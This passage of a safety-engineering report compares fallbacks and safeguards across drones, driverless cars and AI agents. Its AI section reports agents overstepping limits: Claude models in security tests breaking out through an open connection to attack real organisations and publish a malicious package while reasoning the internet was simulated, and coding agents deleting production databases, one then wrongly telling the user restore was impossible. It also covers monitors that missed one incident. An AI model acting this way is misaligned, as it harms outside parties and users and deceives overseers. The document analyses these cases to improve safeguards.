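All 14 tests succeeded, but not perfectly. The measured acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls were more complicated than the modeled ones. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot pushed against them, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Fourteen successes also cannot establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be nearly one in five.

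An earlier test by the same group is more relevant to consumer drones. A quadcopter using the method stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

NASA's Safeguard applies a similar idea to geofencing, with a unit that works separately from the autopilot. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) describes a warning area around a no-fly zone and, closer in, an area where the system ends the flight. The paper gives no test results for Safeguard.

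#### The cost of switching when nothing is wrong

A monitor that switches early also switches more often by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it checks ten times a second and wrongly predicts an escape once in a million checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises a false alarm about once every 28 hours. If the drone would have escaped once in 1,000 hours without the monitor, there are about 36 false alarms for every real one.

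When most of a safeguard's triggers are false alarms, a hover response is merely annoying, but if the response is to cut the motors, the crashes it causes will far outnumber the escapes it prevents. SORA accounts for this by counting an unplanned termination as a loss of control, even if the drone is still inside its operational volume. An inner boundary with a milder response, as in PX4, reduces the problem.

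Designers of fighter jets have faced the same trade-off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for a system that automatically pulls a jet up before it hits the ground. It must not activate during landings or mid-air refuelling, its terrain data must be accurate enough to avoid nuisance alarms, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. It must also stay off if a subsystem it depends on has failed. That makes sense when a pilot is on board to keep flying. For a drone that has lost its link, the UK's option of acting on a navigation failure is safer if the ground below is clear.

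#### The cost of proving that the monitor works

With run-time assurance, engineers have to show that the monitor, rather than the system it supervises, works correctly. The monitor also depends on trustworthy position data, so they have to examine its sensors and power supply as well as its code.

The 2026 paper on drone swarms proposes a monitor on separate hardware, developed to the second-highest of aviation's assurance levels. The extra size, weight and power restrict the design to drones of more than 10 kg, while a Phantom 4 weighs about 1.4 kg. An ordinary monitor under the ASTM standard can go on any drone, and the paper rates its size, weight and power requirements as low to medium. Most consumer drones can therefore carry the ordinary monitor but currently can't carry the stronger one.

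*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes research flights with another layer of protection. If the aircraft breaks certain limits, a separate system hands control to a human safety pilot, whether the neural network or its monitor is at fault. A drone that has lost its link can't use this protection because no pilot can take control.

### The monitor enforces only the boundary it was given

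The F-16 tests show the main limitation of run-time assurance, which is that a monitor prevents only the failures its designers specified. The system enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and position, but not on speed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly even though the monitor had not malfunctioned. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

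The prediction can also be incomplete. The model in those tests left out wind, which affects a fighter jet much less than it affects a quadcopter. At Poole, a monitor that left out wind would have predicted that the drone could fly home.

An independent monitor does not solve this. It would not have helped at Orlando if the crew had loaded the same coordinates into it.

Fences catch large position errors more easily than small ones. At Ballina, a correctly placed fence a few kilometres across would have stopped the flight north within minutes, even though nobody knew the home point was wrong. A fence drawn on the same badly referenced picture might also have helped. The picture covered about 6,400 km, so a fence that began 1% of the way down would have started about 64 km north of the beach. The helicopter's satellite receiver would have placed it outside that fence before launch, and the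 software could have blocked take-off. The 18-metre error at Orlando was apparently too small for a fence to catch.

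## Driverless cars: when stopping is the fallback

A driverless car, unlike a drone, can stop where it is without falling. Stopping is therefore the usual last resort when the car cannot continue, and engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that under the industry's standard definition the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk can be high, for example if the car stops on a railway crossing.

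A car can reach this state in several ways. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked its cars' possible faults by severity, according to an investigation report it released (Cruise, 2024). With a moderate fault, the car pulled over at the roadside. With a worse one, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If its main driving system failed completely, it stopped in its lane. PX4's fallbacks for drones follow the same pattern.

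### San Francisco 2023: a stop that lasted 0.05 seconds

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when she paused in the path of a Nissan. The driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Cruise later hired a law firm to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision from the car's data.

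| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | Pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | Cruise car begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 s | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | Cruise car stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | Cruise car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
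| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 s | Cruise car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it first stopped. But Cruise's software chose its response partly by which part of the car had been hit, which it determined from tracking data recorded just before the collision. She was on the ground, so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

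The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. Like a wrong home point, such an error may do no harm until a fallback relies on the data. Exponent called the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

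The false assumption was that the software would know where a person was before it moved the car. Cruise removed many technical details from the public version of Exponent's analysis, so outsiders cannot tell what the software was meant to do when that location was uncertain.

A different check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back one wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction and stopped the car. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check helped, although nobody had designed it to detect people, because it used measurements that the tracking error had not affected.

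Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision. The remote staff were connected within five seconds, and one later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, so a short wait might well have been enough. But a waiting car blocks the road. Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews and traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. His advice still seems right after a collision with a person, since blocking a lane is usually less harmful than driving over someone.

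Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless units. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update, the car would have stayed still. Cruise estimated that without the update, the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in the five million miles its cars had driven was between about 5% and 39%. Test driving could easily have missed the defect. A larger fleet would probably have encountered it, because 100 million miles would bring one to ten such collisions on average.

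California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. The law firm concluded that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees had been told about it by then. As at Goodwood, the regulator depended on the company's account. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the federal road safety regulator closed its own investigation in January 2025, after Cruise went out of business.

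### San Francisco 2025: waiting for an answer

The Cruise car moved without waiting for help, but on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in the same city waited for help that was slow to arrive.

A power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays put until it gets an answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that this caused no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

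Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

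Unlike most of the drone record, these figures include successes as well as failures. Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it voluntarily. The city still does not know where the cars stopped or for how long.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

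The two accounts do not fully agree. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, but the city's records show at least four such incidents. At about 2:20 p.m., well before Waymo says the trouble began, firefighters also found a Waymo blocking traffic at the substation that had caused the power cut. That car may have stopped for a different reason.

The false assumption was that a remote worker would always answer soon. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalling looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But letting a car wait indefinitely is also a design decision, whereas a drone that loses its link waits only a few seconds before doing something else.

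A time limit on waiting for an answer would help only if the car had a safe next step, and that depends on why it stopped. At a dark traffic signal, it could take its turn like other drivers or find somewhere to park. After hitting a pedestrian, it should stay still however long the answer takes.

### Many cars asking for help at once

A drone that loses its link usually has its own pilot, and return-to-home works without a response from anyone. Waymo's cars share a pool of remote workers. This is efficient as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut causes many of them to need it at once.

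If *N* cars each make *r* requests an hour, and *c* workers can each answer *m* requests an hour, the queue grows by this many requests an hour:

*Nr* − *cm*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten workers answer requests from 800 cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. The workers can then handle 1,200 requests an hour. If each car makes one request an hour, they have capacity to spare. If each car makes two, the queue grows by 400 an hour. After 15 minutes, about 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker. Doubling the fleet without hiring more workers would have the same effect as doubling each car's requests.

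Stalled cars can trap other cars, which may then need help too. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a post published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

A power cut can also disrupt the connection to the remote workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this power cut affected mobile phone networks, although Waymo blamed the delays on the backlog. If the connection fails, hiring more workers won't help, and the car needs a fallback that works without them.

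The hotline for emergency crews was supposed to be another way to get a car moved. But according to the local transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, like the one at Poole. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

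Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A similar alert for position errors could have helped the crew in Melbourne. Waymo can now also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue but removes some human checks. How much this reduces safety depends on how often remote workers had told cars not to go, and Waymo gave no figure for this in its answer to the regulator.

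San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. The queue calculation supports scaling the plans, because a pool of workers large enough for a small fleet can fall behind quickly as the fleet grows.

Timing also matters. The pilot at Orlando let the show continue after the collisions. Waymo did stop its service, but only about an hour after the surge began. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The cars still had to park or return to a depot, and many presumably had to cross dark intersections on the way. Clearing the streets would have been easier before the queue formed.

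### Closed freeways in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back freeway traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers the company's commercial service and its driverless testing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

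Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second such pause that year.

Here the false assumption was in the operating limits. Waymo's permit let the cars use freeways on the assumption that they could handle conditions there, including closures. A car that does not recognise a closure will not stop for it or request help, so more remote workers might not have prevented these incidents. The cars at the dark traffic signals in San Francisco, by contrast, had at least detected their own uncertainty.

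The ban works like a geofence around a whole type of road. It is easy to enforce because a car's map shows which roads are freeways, so the car does not have to recognise cones or police cars. But it also prevents freeway trips that would have gone well. A narrower ban would cover only the closed stretches, but the cars would then need current data on temporary closures. DJI's experience with temporary flight restrictions shows what can happen when such data does not arrive.

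Stopping is also a worse fallback on a freeway than on a city street, where a car stopped in its lane may be reasonably safe. Exponent's analysis for Cruise estimates that drivers take about two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. At 25 mph, a driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop behind a stationary car. At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 143 metres, so a car stopped in a freeway lane may be dangerous.

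### Failures and overall safety

These failures have to be weighed against how the cars perform overall. After the power cut, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety", but gave no crash rates to compare with those of human drivers.

If Waymo's cars do crash less often than human drivers, taking them all off the road over these incidents could lead to more injuries, because people would drive themselves or ride with human drivers instead. That is a reason to prefer a limited restriction like the freeway ban. But the average crash rate across all driving is a poor measure of how the cars perform in road closures or power cuts, which make up a small share of their miles.

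Crash rates also leave out delays. They would not include the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in San Francisco, even if the delay had harmed the patient. To judge stopping as a fallback, regulators would need to know how often stopped cars block emergency vehicles and for how long, which is why the city is asking for the times and locations of Waymo's stops.

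## AI agents that acted outside their intended limits

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, AI agents carried on when they should have stopped. An agent can usually stop more safely than a drone, which may fall, or a car, which may block an ambulance. Stopping can still cause trouble if it leaves a change to a database half finished.

An agent is a program in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A person may set the goal and come back hours later.

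### Instructions and technical barriers

An agent's permissions determine which files, accounts and services it can use, and what it can do with them. A sandbox limits which computers the agent can reach. Both are technical barriers, because they work whatever the model tries to do. An instruction is text the model reads, so it works only if the model follows it.

An instruction to an agent is easy to confuse with a technical restriction on it. "The agent can't touch the live database" may mean that the agent was instructed not to in its prompt, or that it has no password for the database.

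| Limit | Type | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt that forbids changes | Instruction | The model does not follow it |
| Software that holds each command until a person approves it | Barrier | The person approves a command without understanding it |
| An account that can read data but not change it | Barrier | The agent finds another account with more access |
| A sandbox with no internet connection | Barrier | Somebody leaves a connection open |

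A prompt can also describe a barrier, for example by stating that the agent has no internet access. If the barrier is missing, the model plans its work around a false assumption. This happened in security tests of models made by the AI company Anthropic.

### Security tests with an open connection

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In one kind of test, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic began searching its records of these tests after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

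Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search. The four incidents involved four models and seven test runs.

| Model | Runs | False assumption | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
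| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the fictional target's name was part of the exercise | The model never stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The public software repository it had reached was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | The internet was a replica, and nearby systems were other contestants' targets | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
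| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Anthropic had not yet analysed this run in depth | The model attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Every prompt specified that the model had no internet access, but this was false because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The specification also lacked a limit, since the prompts did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

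Someone could have found the open connection before the test by trying to reach an outside website from every machine in the exercise. Checking only the research model's own machine would have missed it, because the model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking.

Nobody noticed during the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have monitored the tests in real time and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

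Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six of the seven cases, or about one in every 23,500 runs. To estimate the chance that a model will enter a real system if its sandbox is open, Anthropic would instead have to count only the runs in which a connection was open and the model had a reason to look for one. It later searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of test and from training, and found no further cases of similar severity.

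### Evidence that the models discounted

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Early in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the websites' identities and partly because the date, which was correct, was in 2026.

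The repository removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. They probably all belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. In its reasoning, the model described these real scanners as scripted parts of the exercise, and it then entered one company's database.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the evidence by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in the original run.

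This comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to doubt signs that it was on the real internet. The copies saw the results without that context. The original model was also not asked to classify each result. But enough evidence should outweigh a false statement in a prompt. If the prompt had justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against its being on the real internet, ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet, would have brought the odds to about even.

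In a more convincing experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be dealing with a real target rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs, so a false belief alone can't explain those actions.

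Only an unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. The drone pilot off Staten Island had similarly taken the lack of warnings in an app as permission to fly. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

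### A task that could no longer succeed

The research model worked as intended until its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then searched for the missing target and ended up on the internet. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and entered outsiders' systems. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign, since the model had stopped without being told to. But when it replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability that it would have stopped after *k* stretches would be:

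1 − 0.945^*k*

This reaches one half after about 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model could have continued indefinitely.

The task had no fallback for a missing target. Anthropic tested one by adding a command that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and the model gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target shut down, the model always used the command within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time.

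Quitting was the right decision here because the target was gone. The experiment does not show how often the model would give up on a difficult task it could have finished. An agent that quits too easily would be of little use, like a drone that lands whenever it briefly loses signal.

### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and such exercises commonly include realistic details.

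By September, Anthropic had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. It called the first "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and the second "recklessness", in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to hide what they had done.

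Both explanations seem necessary. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned, but the open connection does not explain why the models carried on for so long. The helicopter at Ballina followed its stored home point because it had no way to check it. The Claude models had evidence that something was wrong, and Opus 4.7 even correctly concluded that its target was real.

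The September assessment is limited because Anthropic was judging its own products, often used other AI models to classify the results, and could not find a single root cause in the training. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

Closing the connection is also impossible when an agent needs the internet for its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

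### A database deleted during a code freeze

The Anthropic models had no list of permitted targets. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI, deleted a company's live database despite having clear limits.

The database belonged to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records that the software was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change it, and that the agent had repeatedly been told to leave it alone. According to SFist (2025), the agent was also told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

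No technical barrier enforced these limits. The agent was working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it could also alter the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible".

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the restore function had worked. If he had trusted the agent's answer, he might have given up on recoverable data.

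The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause of the deletion. In Anthropic's later experiments, models gave different accounts of their actions depending on how researchers phrased the question.

Replit began separating development databases from production databases automatically. It also improved its restore function and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because the agent can't delete a database it can't reach. But an agent sometimes needs access to a production system to repair a fault there, and somebody then has to decide how much access to give it.

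### Backups that the same command could delete

Lemkin still had a working restore function, but PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, initially appeared to have lost its backups as well as its production database. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent ran into a problem with login details and, instead of asking for help, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

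In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported that an AI agent had deleted the production database and all backups of its volume with a single command in nine seconds. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It evidently had access to those rules, but they did not stop the command.

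The AI agent's deletion of PocketOS's production database and backups was a common-cause failure, like the loose battery at Poole, because the same permission gave access to both. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS's infrastructure provider, Railway, was eventually able to restore the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then added guardrails and applied its 48-hour deletion delay more widely. Nobody can review and reverse a command in nine seconds, but 48 hours is usually enough to notice that a database is missing. A delay also works without anyone deciding in advance whether a deletion is a mistake. However, customers with a good reason to erase data immediately may have to wait.

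### Rules that tell a model to stop

AI companies are also writing general rules for what a model should do when it can't finish a task properly, such as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would never allow Microsoft's models to resist correction or shutdown, and would count any violation as a failure. A model that could complete a task only by working around a rule would therefore have to fail the task.

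The two requirements cover different situations. Accepting shutdown helps only if someone orders it, and in the Anthropic tests nobody was watching closely enough to do so. A model can fail a task rather than break a rule without anyone intervening, but only if it recognises that its next step would break one. Opus 4.7 assumed its target was part of the exercise, so the second requirement alone might not have stopped it.

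Microsoft's 37-page code of conduct is meant to guide AI models developed from 2027 onwards, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. There is no evidence yet of how well models follow the code, because the company planned to collect public comments for six weeks before using it in training.

The Anthropic experiments offer some evidence about rules of this kind. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent text. The figure fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

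These figures suggest that a single instruction at the start of a long job is a weak safeguard, since the Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. But the researchers added the reminder when the model was already on a harmful course. The same rule in the opening prompt might have kept it off that course, and Anthropic thought in July that clear limits would probably have prevented the models from going online.

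In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case.

Because models don't follow rules reliably, Anthropic also uses separate programs, called monitors, to look for dangerous behaviour. It tested several on the records of the three incidents disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, the false assumption it was supposed to detect. The geofence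 at Orlando had a similar flaw, because it had moved with the misplaced show.

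## Which drone practices carry over to AI systems

Giving the safeguard its own source of information would fix both the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident and the misplaced fence at Orlando. Other lessons from drones transfer less directly, because a drone's fallback relies on facts about drones, such as a radio link that goes silent when it fails and a take-off point where a landing is usually safe. Each of the seven practices below depends on a different condition, and carries over only to AI systems for which something similar is true.

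### Check the fallback's stored values before each start

The helicopter at Ballina flew normally for seven minutes with its home point set about 1,200 km away, because only the automatic return used that value. An AI agent's fallback also depends on values that the agent never uses in its normal work, such as the location of a backup, the password for restoring it or the name of the person to call.

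Instructions for undoing an action can be wrong too. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes by how fully their effects can be reversed. The draft list rated saving a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as exactly reversible. But when Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented undo command, it did not restore everything if the user had been partway through merging two versions.

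Software is often easier to test than drones, since a company can restore a backup onto a spare machine without endangering anyone. But an agent may start thousands of times a day, so a full test each day and a quick automatic comparison at each start would be more realistic than a full test every time. The comparison needs an independent source, such as a staff directory that shows whether the person to call still works at the company.

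### Confirm that the fallback is achievable now

The drone at Poole could have flown home 48 seconds after take-off, but not six minutes later. An AI agent can likewise lose the ability to undo its work. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. When an action counts as reversible only because of a saved copy, their system requires the copy to be confirmed before the action, and otherwise treats the action as harder to reverse.

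Even a good saved copy can become unsafe to restore if someone else has since edited the file. In file tests, restoring the agent's saved copy erased a colleague's later edits. A more careful method kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph from the agent's changes, and left the file unchanged when the two sets of changes overlapped.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the tools available for a task determine how much of it is reversible, so developers can know this before the task begins. This helps with planning, but the file tests show why the agent also needs to check reversibility during the task. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of steps to reverse each action before taking it, and rejects the action if reversal looks too doubtful.

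These checks work only if developers know what the fallback needs. Nobody at the police force in Poole knew that the drone limited its own tilt. Similarly, a check would not work if an agent had an undocumented limit on how many records it could restore in an hour.

### Let lost supervision trigger the fallback

At Goodwood, the aircraft would stop only if it received a signal, and the crew could not tell whether the signal would get through. The AAIB notes that the pilot's transmitter had a lost-connection alarm but the kill switch did not. In Anthropic's security tests, models worked unnoticed for up to 34 hours, and the lack of a supervisor did not trigger a stop.

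When an agent needs an answer from a person, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes suspending it until a person or a more authorised system responds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) instead lets the agent attach a default answer, which takes effect if nobody responds in time. In one example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one, and the agent asks a colleague what to do.

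Waymo's cars showed the risk of waiting without a time limit. But if the default is to go ahead when nobody replies in time, silence counts as approval. A default that changes nothing, such as keeping both orders for now, is safer when a delay would do little harm.

This practice transfers only if the signal comes from actual supervision. A server can keep sending an all-clear signal while the person who should be watching is asleep, and even a person who responds may not be paying attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that people get used to requests, misunderstand the risk or rubber-stamp the agent's confidently worded recommendations. A person's decision on a sample of the agent's recent work would be better evidence of supervision than a click.

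### Keep the boundary's data separate from the task's

In Orlando, one wrong heading moved both the flight paths and the fence. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent is to let the model that plans the task also write the agent's limits or recovery plan. *POLAR* describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that relies on recovery steps a language model writes when it sets up the work. If the model gets the task wrong, those steps may contain the same error. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes ShieldAgent, which instead takes its rules from policy documents and checks the agent's actions against them.

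This practice requires drawing the boundary from a source that the task has not influenced. For Anthropic's tests, engineers could have listed the permitted machines from their records of building the exercise and blocked everything else. Keeping two sources takes work, because staff who change the task also have to update the boundary, and any mismatch will block legitimate work. But a mismatch that appears before the task starts does little harm and may reveal a mistake.

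### Size margins to the reaction time

The buffer at Goodwood gave the crew about two seconds to react at the permitted speed. For an agent that makes many small decisions, the equivalent of the buffer's width is the amount of harm the company can accept before somebody steps in. It has to be at least:

harm per minute × minutes needed to react

An agent that pays out $80 a minute can pay out $1,200 in the 15 minutes a supervisor needs to stop it. If that is too much, the company has to slow the agent down, shorten the supervisor's reaction time or cap the payments.

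Early warnings give people more time to respond. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation before it happens, with a computing delay of about 100 milliseconds in driving scenarios. According to a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it can give 15.84 seconds of warning in autonomous driving without false alarms. That is enough time for someone already watching the road, but not for a supervisor who first has to read what an agent has been doing.

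This kind of margin helps only if harm builds gradually. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage, but a deletion delay like Railway's creates a margin in such cases.

### Announce when a safeguard is off

In 2017 DJI switched off its warnings about temporary restrictions without telling pilots, whose map looked the same as before. Messages also need to stay visible. At Poole, they disappeared after a few seconds. The AAIB reports that the app for the force's newer drones has a bell icon with a red number, so pilots can find messages they missed.

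Anthropic deliberately ran its security tests without the safeguards that come with its released models, a practice it describes as standard for such tests. This made isolation from the internet especially important for protecting outsiders. Nobody knew the isolation was missing, so Anthropic could not have announced the gap the way DJI could have announced its decision.

This practice carries over fully only if the software can detect that a safeguard is off. For example, a sandbox could try to reach an outside website every minute and halt the test if it succeeded. An alert should go to the people who rely on the safeguard, but the agent does not need it. Alerts also have to be rare enough that people will read them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that people review requests less well when the requests are too frequent or rushed, and the same is probably true of warnings.

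### Limit access and power in advance

The aircraft at Goodwood finally came down because its battery ran out, which required no signal. A fixed spending budget or a password that expires after an hour can limit an AI agent in much the same way.

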